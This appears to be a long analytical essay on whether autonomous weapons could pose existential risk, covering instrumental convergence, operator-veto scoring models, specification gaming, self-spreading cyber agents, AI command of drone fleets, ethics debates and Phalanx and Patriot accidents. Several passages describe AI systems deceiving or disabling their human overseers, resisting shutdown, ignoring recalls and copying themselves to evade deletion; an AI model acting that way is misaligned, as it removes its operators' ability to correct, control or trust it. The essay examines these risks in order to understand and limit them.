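The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a chess-playing robot to explain why a system with a fixed goal would develop instrumental goals as means to it. At a 2008 workshop, he followed a speaker on the ethics of military robots who had suggested that some of the audience might have preferred to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that chess machines could be harmful too (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, published transcript). He argued that a sufficiently powerful one would resist being turned off, because a robot that is off wins no games. It would also break into other computers to get more processing power, and it would not care whom this hurt unless its designers had made it care.

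*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because achieving them would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists five: survival, protection of the agent's goals from alteration, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

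Reasons to survive and to resist changes to a goal apply unevenly to weapons. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it would have a reason to survive only until then. Software that directs a hundred munitions would have a reason to keep running for the whole campaign. It would also have a reason to stop a commander from deleting a type of radar from its target list, because the deletion would mean fewer successes as measured by the current list.

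A modest goal does not guarantee that an AI will stop acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again and again, and keep acquiring resources for further counts as long as this had no downside and no other action served its goal better. A system ordered to destroy four launchers might similarly keep sending drones to inspect the wrecks. A deadline would stop this, which is another reason for time limits.

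Bostrom also limits the thesis in a way that applies to present weapons. Agents with no easy way to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often have too little to gain from seeking them. The munition, for example, can't buy fuel and has nowhere to store it.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's conclusion altogether. It argues that people define the space of moves a chess program searches, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would let the program search the same moves faster, but breaking into another computer isn't one of them. The post concedes that a program with a wider space of moves might well find such tactics. It adds that if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people,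 it would be no surprise if the drone killed its opponent.

The munition's limited range of actions explains its safety better than its fixed task does. Nothing it can do affects its commander, so no goal could lead it to act against him. But this safety depends on the system's competence and means, and both change when somebody gives it more possible actions. A general-purpose model with access to a computer can search through almost anything a person could do by typing.

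### Ten launchers and a veto

To illustrate the effect, suppose a system scores 10 points for every missile launcher it destroys and finds ten launchers on each mission. A human operator watches and forbids 40% of the strikes, for instance when a launcher is parked beside a clinic. If the operator says nothing, the strike goes ahead.

One version of the system can only steer. When the operator forbids a strike, the warhead locks, and steering can't unlock it or change the operator's mind. The system's best policy is to fly straight to the six launchers it may attack, which earns 60 points. Flying to the other four would earn nothing, so the system maximizes its score by obeying the operator every time.

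Another version can also predict what the operator will do and affect what he sees and hears. It can calculate that it would score 100 points if he never refused. His veto lowers its score by 40 points a mission, so it would score higher if it removed the veto in any way that lost it fewer than 40 points. It might switch off its own radio or crop the clinic out of the picture.

The task and the score are the same in both versions. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues more generally that two agents with identical goals can pose very different risks if only one of them can model the people who control it. For almost any goal that an agent treats as settled, a possible human override is an obstacle. Whether the agent tries to weaken the override depends on whether it has a worthwhile way to do so. If it has none, Clark calls the result a "regret" instead of an incentive.

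Suppose that interference works with probability *p*, and that if it fails the operator recalls the system, which then scores nothing. Interference pays when

100*p* > 60

or when it has more than a 60% chance of success. If the operator forbade only 10% of strikes, the system would score 90 by obeying, and interference would need a better than 90% chance. A strict operator therefore gives the system more reason to get round him. One who approves everything is perfectly safe from it, but isn't much use as a safeguard.

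One possible repair is to award 10 points whenever the system accepts a refusal. It would then score 100 whatever the operator said. But it could also earn points by proposing to bomb hospitals and accepting the operator's refusal, so the scoring would reward it for making many unacceptable proposals.

A better repair is to make the system unsure what its score ought to be. Suppose it believes that destroying a launcher is worth 10 points if nobody else gets hurt and −50 if a clinic goes up with it, and that a refusal is evidence of a clinic. If *q* is the probability that a forbidden strike would hit one, the strike is worth

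10(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 10 − 60*q*

which is negative when *q* is more than one in six. A system that took refusals this seriously would want to hear them. Clark accepts that such an agent would defer to people, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are reasonably rational. This is awkward for the fixed-task argument, which finds safety in a goal that never changes. Here the safer system is the one that treats its orders as an imperfect guide to what its commanders want.

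### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a very similar story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), a drone in a simulation had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each strike. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated the human's refusals as interference and attacked him.

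Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the next part of the colonel's story, in which the trainers taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower he used to stop it.

None of this happened, even in a simulation. On June 2 the society added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken, and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes his clarification: "We've never run that experiment". People still repeat the original version as a test result, but it is not evidence about how drones behave.

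The thought experiment is quite good, but it depends on two assumptions that are easy to miss. First, the drone's software must represent that refusals come from a particular person and travel through a particular tower, which takes far more information than recognising a missile site. Second, the absence of a refusal must count as permission to strike. If the warhead needed explicit approval for each strike, a drone that destroyed the tower could no longer receive approval and would earn no more points.

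Requiring a "yes" would therefore remove the incentive for violence against the operator, but not the incentive for deception. A system that needs approval gains from anything that makes approval more likely, such as cropping the clinic out of a picture. The penalty in Hamilton's story has the same weakness, because it rules out one way of getting around the operator but leaves the reason for doing so in place.

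### Learning the wrong task

The launcher example assumes that the system pursues the score people gave it. With machine learning, the task it performs can differ from the one they intended in two common ways.

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that put a bucket over its head because its trainers rewarded it for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see. Another system was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top edge. It stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

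Goal misgeneralisation can happen even with a good objective, if a different goal gives the same results in training. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Later, in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which Alycia Colijn and Heramb Podar wrote in response to the UN negotiations, applies these ideas to weapons through invented scenarios. In one, a system is tasked with reducing the enemy's presence, which its designers measure by the amount of gunfire its microphones detect, and it starts attacking building sites and firework displays. In another, a surveillance drone meant to follow enemy movements follows aid convoys instead. In a third, a weapon learns to attack whatever it classifies as important to the enemy's supplies, and moves on to bridges and power stations.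 In a fourth, a unit ordered to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall.

The scenarios need very different machines. The attack on the fireworks would need only a microphone and a simple classifier. The convoy case may be an ordinary recognition error, since a drone that mistakes aid lorries for army lorries still has the right goal. A system that chooses power stations as targets needs some model of how the enemy's army works, and one that disregards a recall because it conflicts with the mission has to represent both. Only the last two scenarios go beyond what a narrow weapon could do, and these are the ones relevant to existential risk.

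The simple failures still weaken the premise that people fix the task, because people who train a weapon fix only the measurement or the examples. Testing helps, but Colijn and Podar criticise the UN group's draft of September 2024 for relying on it too heavily. A test can only cover conditions that somebody anticipated, and in war the enemy changes conditions on purpose. If the enemy changes its uniforms in the second year, a system that passed every test in the first may no longer identify people correctly.

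Outside such scenarios, a systematic review cited in *Institutional AI* (2026) found strong evidence of specification gaming in many systems, growing evidence of goal misgeneralisation, and no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. Some leading models have resisted shutdown in tests, but this is weak evidence about what they would do if a catastrophe were at stake, as Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

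Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become less of a problem as systems improve. The agent that hoarded keys was very simple, whereas any current language model can explain why hoarding them is a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is an advantage of general systems over simple ones, and a language model would be much less likely than a microphone to confuse fireworks with gunfire. But asking a model a question in a chat window tests whether it understands what people want, not whether it acts on that understanding when a score rewards something else. The system that cropped the clinic out of the picture would also need to understand very well what the operator wanted.

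### From target recogniser to director of a force

Weapons are unlikely to go from matching pulses to running wars in one step. The premises of the fixed-task argument are that (1) people set the weapon's limits, (2) a dangerous AI would need certain broad abilities, and (3) weapons lack those abilities. The table describes four stages and shows which premise weakens at each.

| Stage | What people specify | What the system works out | What weakens |
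|---|---|---|---|
| Target recogniser | Target profile, area and time | Whether an object matches | Premise 1, slightly, if it learned the profile from examples |
| Route planner | The same | How to reach the target | Premise 3, in part: the weapon now plans |
| Mission planner | An effect, such as "no working air defences in this valley until dawn" | What to attack, in what order and with which weapons | Premise 1: the system writes the target list. Premise 3: its competence is much broader |
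| Director of a force | The aim of a campaign | Missions, supplies, intelligence, and what to report to headquarters | Premise 3 fails |

Moving to a mission planner weakens the argument most, because the system then chooses nearly everything except the purpose, as the drone did when it went from targeting a radar to targeting its generator and then the diesel lorries. The area limit and the deadline may still hold, and they are useful.

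A mission planner also has to account for its own side, including drones that run out of fuel, radio links that fail and commanders who change their minds mid-mission. Engineers would add this for ordinary military reasons, because a planner that can't predict a recall makes bad plans. But predicting a recall and its consequences is a large part of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which the munition lacks. A weapons programme could therefore produce that ability without anyone intending to build an AI that understands its own situation.

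At the last stage, the system would need to be competent at most of what a general staff does. Turchin's list of future military AI includes strategic planning, intelligence, the coordination of all units and the organisation of arms production. Such a system would meet premise 2's requirement for a dangerous AI, so the fixed-task argument would no longer be a reason to think it safe. This wouldn't prove that the system was dangerous, since it could have the ability without misusing it.

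At any stage, people can limit the actions a planning system can take. If it prints a plan, and officers read the plan and load the target lists themselves, the system only advises. Armed forces have begun using general-purpose models in this way for some staff work. The arrangement is a safeguard as long as the officers have time to disagree with the plan.

### A general system in command of narrow weapons

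The weapons themselves might never become general. Suppose a country has 100,000 drones, each able only to fly to an area and attack whatever matches its target profile. Each drone satisfies premise 1, and would still satisfy it if a general AI system gained control of the computers that load the profiles, because no drone can change its own limits. But the force as a whole would then attack whatever the AI chose.

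Turchin suggests simple restrictions on drones, such as an instruction to switch off after ten hours or to stay within a defined area. These limits protect people from the drone, but whether they also protect people from a new commander depends on how they are implemented. A timer built into the hardware would apply no matter who was in command. If the limit is in software that headquarters can update by radio, anyone with access to the update server could remove it.

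An AI could gain command of military robots through a cyberattack, or people could give it command because it was better at the job. Turchin thinks a moderately superhuman AI would be especially likely to use existing military robots. Some writers on superintelligence expect an AI to invent its own weapons, starting with advances in biochemistry, but Turchin argues that a less capable AI, or one in a hurry, could use weapons that people had already built.

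More generally, Turchin says that a standing robotic army lowers the "computational complexity of omnicide", or how hard a problem a machine would have to solve to kill everyone. Without such an army, an AI would have to do something like design a pathogen, find people to make it and keep them from realising what it was for. With one, he says, fairly simple malicious software might be enough. An AI needs less competence to do great harm if people have already built the means, which weakens premise 2. The growing generality of weapons does not affect that premise.

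However, "Omnicide" claims too much. No existing drone force could kill everyone, and drones become very inefficient once the survivors scatter. Of the four things RAND thought an AI would need to cause extinction, a robotic army supplies much of the control over physical systems. It also reduces the need for persuasion, since the AI would not have to persuade drones to fire. But it does not supply the objective of causing extinction, and it increases the AI's dependence on human maintainers, because 100,000 drones require a lot of maintenance.

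Mass killing and coercion are more realistic dangers. An AI that controlled a country's drones could threaten that country's government and kill the people best placed to switch it off. It would still be far from permanent control of the world, but it would already have an army without having had to fund one.

### Weapons made of software

A cyber weapon could be general from the start. Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, use the term "military AI cyber agent" for an AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human supervision. They think AI safety researchers have been too vague about how people might lose control of an AI, while military ethicists have concentrated on physical weapons, where the danger has a natural limit. A rogue drone resembles an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel, ammunition or working parts, whereas software can copy itself.

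In their example, a government gives the agent a single instruction, to disrupt another country's election. The agent finds the electoral commission's computers, looks for weaknesses, writes an attack to exploit them and breaks in. It reads the commission's internal documents and learns that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day. It then wipes the servers and the backups eight days before the vote, when there are no paper copies to fall back on.

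The agent in this story never departs from its fixed task, but it chooses the target, the method and the timing. With the munition, a person chose or at least limited all three.

The makers of such an agent would lose control of it if they merely became unable to delete it. Dubber and Lazar describe how it could spread copies or fragments of itself over many networks, so that those remaining could replace any that defenders removed. Designers might build in this ability to make the weapon hard to destroy, or the agent might discover it as a way to achieve its goals. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to aim these weapons at electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening those would be most coercive. Small states might also want one as a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate if an enemy destroyed their leadership.

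In mid-2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. AI tools could already help with every stage of an attack, but the main limitation was agents' ability to run a whole operation on their own judgment. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so this is now less of a limitation.

Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that the agent would be too fragile by pointing out that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, since every packet of data carries a label. They reply to the objection that large models would be too conspicuous to hide by citing thieves who took hundreds of gigabytes from well-defended companies before anyone noticed. This second reply is weaker, because moving a large file once is much easier than running a large model for months on other people's machines, which uses a lot of electricity and slows the machines down.

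Software also depends on supply lines to some extent. An agent that shut down the power grid would shut down many of the computers it was running on.

The harm they have in mind is also smaller than "catastrophic risk" may suggest. The definition they adopt includes, at its lower end, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. That is fewer than the million deaths that Maas and colleagues require for a global catastrophe, and far short of extinction. A long failure of electricity and water across several countries could kill many more, but people could still repair the grid. The agents matter more to existential risk because a general system might use them to take command of something else, such as the army of drones.

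### Would a capable weapon seek power?

The arguments so far show that a general system could have a reason to resist control. Thorstad's main objection is that even if power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise have several goals, some of which count against seizing power.

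One attempt to close this gap is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that, under certain conditions, most possible ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to keep its options open, and so to avoid shutdown, which leaves it with only one option. Thorstad replies that we can infer little from this about any particular agent, which acts only on the rewards it has. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Clark summarises, found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be somewhat biased towards preserving those desires and keeping its choices open, but would have no better than even odds of promoting its own survival.

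Clark answers that we don't need to survey possible goals, because being switched off too early makes any goal that takes time less likely to be achieved. This seems right, and it fits weapons well because we know roughly what would raise their scores. But Clark concedes that the argument establishes only the direction of the incentive, not how strong it is or whether other considerations outweigh it.

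The objection is stronger for general-purpose models than for systems trained on a single task. A general-purpose model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, and its developers have trained it to take account of many things besides its current task, so it is more like Thorstad outside the bank. A system trained only in a simulator that awards points for launchers has no competing goals unless military designers add them, and each added goal that makes the system hesitate also lowers its score.

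A rule that protects people from harm might still not keep them in control of a weapon. Clark argues that an AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but could still have a reason to weaken people's ability to overrule it, since doing so need not hurt anyone. The equivalent rule for a weapon would forbid harming its own side. That would protect the operator's life, but the weapon could still mislead him.

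Thorstad has a stronger point about scale. The launcher system only has to deceive one operator for one afternoon to recover its 40 points, and taking over the world would be a very inefficient way to do that. The incentive to seize power grows with the scope of the system's job. The director of a force answers to a chain of command backed by a government, and it has enough weapons to make defiance worth considering. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim about power-seeking contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which might include an AI in command of a large robotic army but does not include any munition.

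### Commanders, mechanics and fuel

Armies also want their weapons to be predictable, which gives them a better incentive to be careful than most buyers of software have.

However, competition favours the speed and flexibility that Aguirre expects. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Autonomous systems are imminent* that leaving every novel action to a human limits a system to human speed. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to field cyber agents as soon as they can, even without full testing, for fear that rivals will do so first.

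The demand for predictability will probably keep munitions simple for a long time, since a munition that does something unexpected has usually malfunctioned. That demand offers less protection against general planners, because a commander who could predict everything in a plan would have little need for the system that wrote it, and a major purpose of many plans is to surprise the enemy.

The strongest reply for now is that robots still need people to fuel, arm and repair them. If an AI took command of a robotic force tomorrow and the mechanics stopped work, the force would be much weaker within days and close to useless within months. Automated factories and repair shops would weaken this reply, but armies are nowhere near able to operate without mechanics.

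But the mechanics would first have to know that something was wrong. They service the drones because they believe the orders come from their own commanders, and an AI that could imitate those commanders convincingly might keep them working for quite a while. Unlike a munition, a general-purpose model can write a very plausible order.

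## The case that extinction is the wrong question to ask about these weapons

Some people think it is a mistake to ask whether autonomous weapons could end humanity, though they disagree about why. Some who work on AI risk think the weapons take attention away from superintelligence, which they see as the real danger. Humanitarian critics think talk of extinction takes attention away from the people the weapons are killing now. Defenders of the weapons think that machines could fight with more restraint than soldiers, and that a ban based on speculative fears would therefore lead to more deaths.

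### A distraction from superintelligence

Aguirre wrote his 2020 post because he and his colleagues at FLI had the strong impression that many effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and effort) doubted that the weapons mattered much. He had never seen their case in writing. One version, as he understood it, was that the weapons were "somebody else's problem", and that people worried about AI could do more good elsewhere.

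Bogosian had already made part of this case in 2017, arguing that a superintelligence would not need an army's drones because it could manipulate people, hack into computers or build its own robots. If that is right, getting rid of the drones would do almost nothing to protect us from a superintelligence. Turchin's point that a less capable AI might well use an existing robot army is a partial answer. But someone who expects AI to pass quickly through that stage will still think working on drones is a poor use of their time.

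Individual researchers do face this trade-off, since a year spent on a drone treaty can't also be spent on making general AI safe. But that doesn't mean the weapons campaign has left the other cause short of resources. FLI released *Slaughterbots* in 2017 and published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Public concern about superintelligence has grown greatly since then.

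The campaign against these weapons was also too small to have diverted much attention or funding. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, a report for philanthropic donors, Ruhl (2022) called the risks of AI-enabled warfare under-studied and under-funded. Two years later, Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained that the weapons were getting little attention compared with superintelligence, although worrying about them requires fewer assumptions about future technology.

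### Practice for governing general AI

Aguirre's main reply to the AI-risk sceptics is that governing these weapons would be practice for governing general AI. Both involve races between rivals, secrecy, national governments and machines that people may fail to control. In both, he says, early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. The bodies that now deal with AI policy, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military matters so that their members can agree, so they get no practice at the hardest part, which is getting armed rivals to hold back.

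He thought the weapons offered the easiest chance of a first success. They were unpopular. In one survey, 61% of respondents opposed them and 22% supported them, though campaigners had commissioned the survey. Few companies were making money from them. When leading AI researchers voted on a set of principles for their field, the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons received the most support.

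In a reply under the post, Bogosian doubted nearly all of this. He pointed out that people who want general AI developed safely don't want it banned, so a ban on weapons would be practice for the wrong thing. His 2017 essay had gone further, suggesting that armies are a good place to learn how to make AI reliable, because people will demand the most of machines whose job is to kill. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. He wanted governments to practise deciding together which decisions machines should not make.

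Bogosian also asked whether the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, had taught us anything useful about coordinating on general AI. A landmine is arguably a crude autonomous weapon, since whoever steps on it becomes its target. Aguirre thought this was the wrong comparison and preferred the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. He believed people had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology, but didn't say what.

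The history of the two treaties mostly supports Bogosian's claim that arms control seems to work only when the weapons aren't vital to national security. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted the mines back. The great powers did join the biological weapons treaty, but the United States had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for the weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous programme for almost two decades, and the treaty had no inspectors who could discover it.

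These lessons are useful, and "get inspectors" is the kind Aguirre hoped people would learn. But the weapons are a less promising precedent than they were in 2020. Ukraine and Russia have since come to depend on drones, and Bogosian had predicted that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful. One reader also noted, and Aguirre agreed, that rivals can all know they would be better off cooperating and still race, because each fears the others will cheat. If these weapons were the easiest test, the lack of a binding treaty six years later is a bad sign for agreement on general AI.

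### People the weapons are already killing

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones that nobody was steering attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia as people ran for shelter. According to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), the drones' makers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and the operators had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and killed three people, aged 19, 41 and 48, when it exploded beside them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, although the three were not the target.

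The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, discussed the strike that September in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). He was surprisingly unimpressed by the machine, since weapons that home in on a type of target by themselves have existed for a long time. He also wasn't sure this one counted as fully autonomous, because people had chosen the gas cylinders, the petrol station and the moment of launch. It seemed new to him that the user was Russia, that the drone ran on a widely available Nvidia chip, and that civilians had died.

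Sparrow finds it hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine, even one that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. He thinks it is easier to see that something is wrong at the other extreme, where something like the chatbot Claude chooses targets. He expects armies to hand more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people band together to stop them. He therefore accepts much of the fixed-task argument about present weapons but still wants a ban.

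Campaigners usually oppose these weapons on grounds of law, accountability and dignity. The legal objection rests on the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime, but people made that choice before launch, so existing law can deal with it. The law is harder to apply when a trained system attacks something that nobody described to it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that international law governs human decisions and needs new rules that reach beyond what any individual intended.

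Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, thinks armies already know how to assign blame without finding one person who decided to kill. In a bombardment, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. If innocent people die, the army often blames a commander whose procedures were bad. He says an engineer or programmer would be blamed for bad procedures in the same way if an autonomous weapon killed innocent people.

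This answer works well for an army that investigates its own mistakes. It works less well if everyone followed the procedures and nobody foresaw what the software did. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, insists that responsibility in war stays with people either way. She would rather ask whether what we are doing now will lead to a more violent future than ask how to make the weapons comply with the law.

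The objection from dignity is that a machine should not decide who dies, however accurate it is. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the weapons "morally repugnant", as Hale (2026) reported in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*. The objection also appears in the conservative Washington Examiner, where Camosy's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026) argues that putting lives at the mercy of robots goes against the principles of our civilisation.

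Bogosian replies that critics imagine soldiers thinking like philosophers. Infantry often fire machine guns at a position to make the enemy take cover, without aiming at anyone in particular, and they do so under rules of engagement that he describes as an algorithm. It is hard to see why being killed by such fire respects a person's humanity more than being killed by a drone.

Sparrow had already conceded some of this in the article behind his 2016 interview with *Ethics & International Affairs*. He argued that killing by autonomous weapon fails to respect the enemy's humanity, but that the strongest form of this argument requires us to think of the robot as doing the killing. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use, what counts as respect is partly a matter of convention. He thought that was still enough to justify a ban. The laws of war contain similar rules. For example, since 1995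 states have banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, even though it is still legal to shoot and kill them.

### Does worry about extinction crowd out other worries?

Someone could accept all of these grounds and still talk about extinction. The claim that such talk does harm is a separate claim about attention. Nick French, interviewing Sparrow, contrasted weeks of panic about an AI apocalypse with the people AI is already killing. A 2023 essay in Noema had warned that extinction talk could distract regulators and the public from surveillance, disinformation and "military misuse of AI".

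Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) suggests that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war before it is ready. That is possible, but jamming gives armies a reason to want autonomous drones whatever anyone says about AI.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best experimental test, which consisted of three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the various dangers.

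The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

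The immediate harms in these experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses, but not weapons. The experiments also measured what people think just after reading headlines, whereas critics worry more about what governments and foundations do over several years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, calls the distraction claim contested because the findings don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

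Swoboda and colleagues examined some of that institutional evidence and judged the distraction argument largely unsupported. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also cite Grunewald's finding that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as fear of extinction spread, and that funders were still supporting organisations in the field. Google searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" rose too. One of the paper's authors works for FLI, which campaigns on both issues and so has an interest in this conclusion, though readers can check the evidence about the bills for themselves.

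The evidence from legislation is much weaker for weapons than for deepfakes, because civilian AI laws usually leave weapons out. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts military systems. It would have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction, because governments guard their control over defence. So the humanitarian critics are right that regulators neglect these weapons, but talk of extinction is probably not the cause.

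Some recent writing discusses runaway AI and autonomous weapons together. Rebecca Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) opens with two experimental OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked another company, then turns to drones. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026), written for a charity that records the victims of explosive weapons, covers civilian protection, accountability and loss of control together. A few articles can't show what happened to public attention overall, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia would have drawn coverage anyway. Still, if fear of runaway AI were drawing attention away from the weapons, the summer and autumn of 2026 would have been a likely time for it.

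### Lives the weapons might save

Defenders of the weapons object to the extinction question because a ban would also harm people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine could behave better than a soldier because it doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure a person is armed, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend. He often cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

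The philosopher Erich Riesen, in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), adds that remote pilots are physically safe but can still suffer psychological and moral damage from killing, which autonomous weapons would spare them. He also thinks machines could eventually fight with non-lethal force, because a robot can take the risk of capturing an enemy. Both men are defending weapons that can reliably follow the laws of war, which is a demanding condition.

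One reader of Bogosian's essay thought AI systems work well until they suddenly fail, so they might make fewer small mistakes than soldiers but more enormous ones. He suggested letting machines do everything except approve the kill, which he thought would keep nearly all the benefits. Bogosian asked whether a person would have to approve every shot or could give a general order to fire, as commanders do with their troops. That's a fair question, and it's more pressing because jamming can cut a weapon off from the person who approves its shots.

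The larger problem is that the owner decides whether these weapons are used with restraint. An army that wants to spare civilians could use precise weapons to do so, and might save many lives. But Aguirre points out that the same precision would let a government target people by ethnicity, language or clothing, and that choosing victims this way might ease the qualms that otherwise discourage mass killing. The claim that a ban would lead to more deaths is also speculative so far, since nobody has compared autonomous weapons with soldiers across a real war.

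### Limits or acceptance, whatever the risk of extinction

If Sparrow is right about respect, governments should ban machines that hunt people even if they pose no risk of extinction. Such a ban could still allow many other autonomous weapons. Aguirre does not want to prohibit automatic guns that defend ships from missiles, and Sparrow's relaxed attitude to anti-tank mines suggests that he would draw a similar line.

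If Arkin and Riesen are right, governments should accept the weapons once they follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, but could still regulate them. Bogosian's first instinct was that autonomous systems should obey the same treaties as troops, and he accepted testing and international watchdogs. Paul Scharre takes a middle position. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he thought a total ban was unlikely but that "circuit breakers", ways to interrupt a fight between machines, were vital.

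Only the argument from dignity is fully independent of the question of extinction, because it isn't about how many people live or die. Defenders of the life-saving argument can't leave out the risk of nuclear war, because even a very small change in that risk could outweigh the lives they hope to save.

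## How fixed the tasks of weapons in use are

The first premise of the fixed-task argument is that present autonomous weapons act only within a target profile, an area and a period of time that people choose. We can check this against existing weapons by looking at five facts about each: who sets the target profile, how large an area the weapon covers, how long it runs, whether anyone can recall it, and whether its software changes while it is in use. Software changes matter because they could let the weapon rewrite its own limits.

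The quality of the evidence varies a lot. Armed forces have investigated accidents with the older systems and published some of the results. Most information about the newest systems comes from companies that sell them or governments at war.

### Phalanx and Patriot

The Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. The crew sets a few parameters, such as how fast an object must be moving to count as a threat, and switches the gun to automatic. Its computer then tracks nearby objects and fires at any that are fast enough and heading for the ship. The gun cannot tell friend from foe, because it selects targets only by their movement. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a typical anti-ship missile covers in five seconds. The crew can order it to hold fire, but in practice their main decision is when to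 leave it switched on.

Two accidents show how this goes wrong. During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a target drone as intended, then fired again at the wreck as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck another American ship, the Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the USS Jarrett's gun fired at chaff (metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles). The battleship Missouri had released the chaff, and four rounds hit the battleship.

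The Patriot, a radar and a set of launchers that shoot down aircraft and missiles, has a more elaborate profile. It classifies objects by how they fly and whether they answer a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should recognise. On March 23, 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were far too broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. It also found that the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the signal, had probably failed.

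Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. As Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the system had detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without realising that the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as they were ready. The interceptors then locked on to the F/A-18, which was flying nearby. Nobody specifically approved this shot, whereas a person had approved the one at the Tornado. The software's mistakes also differed, since it misclassified the Tornado but never classified the F/A-18 as a missile. In both cases, though, the people around the system had no time to question it and were not in the habit of doing so.

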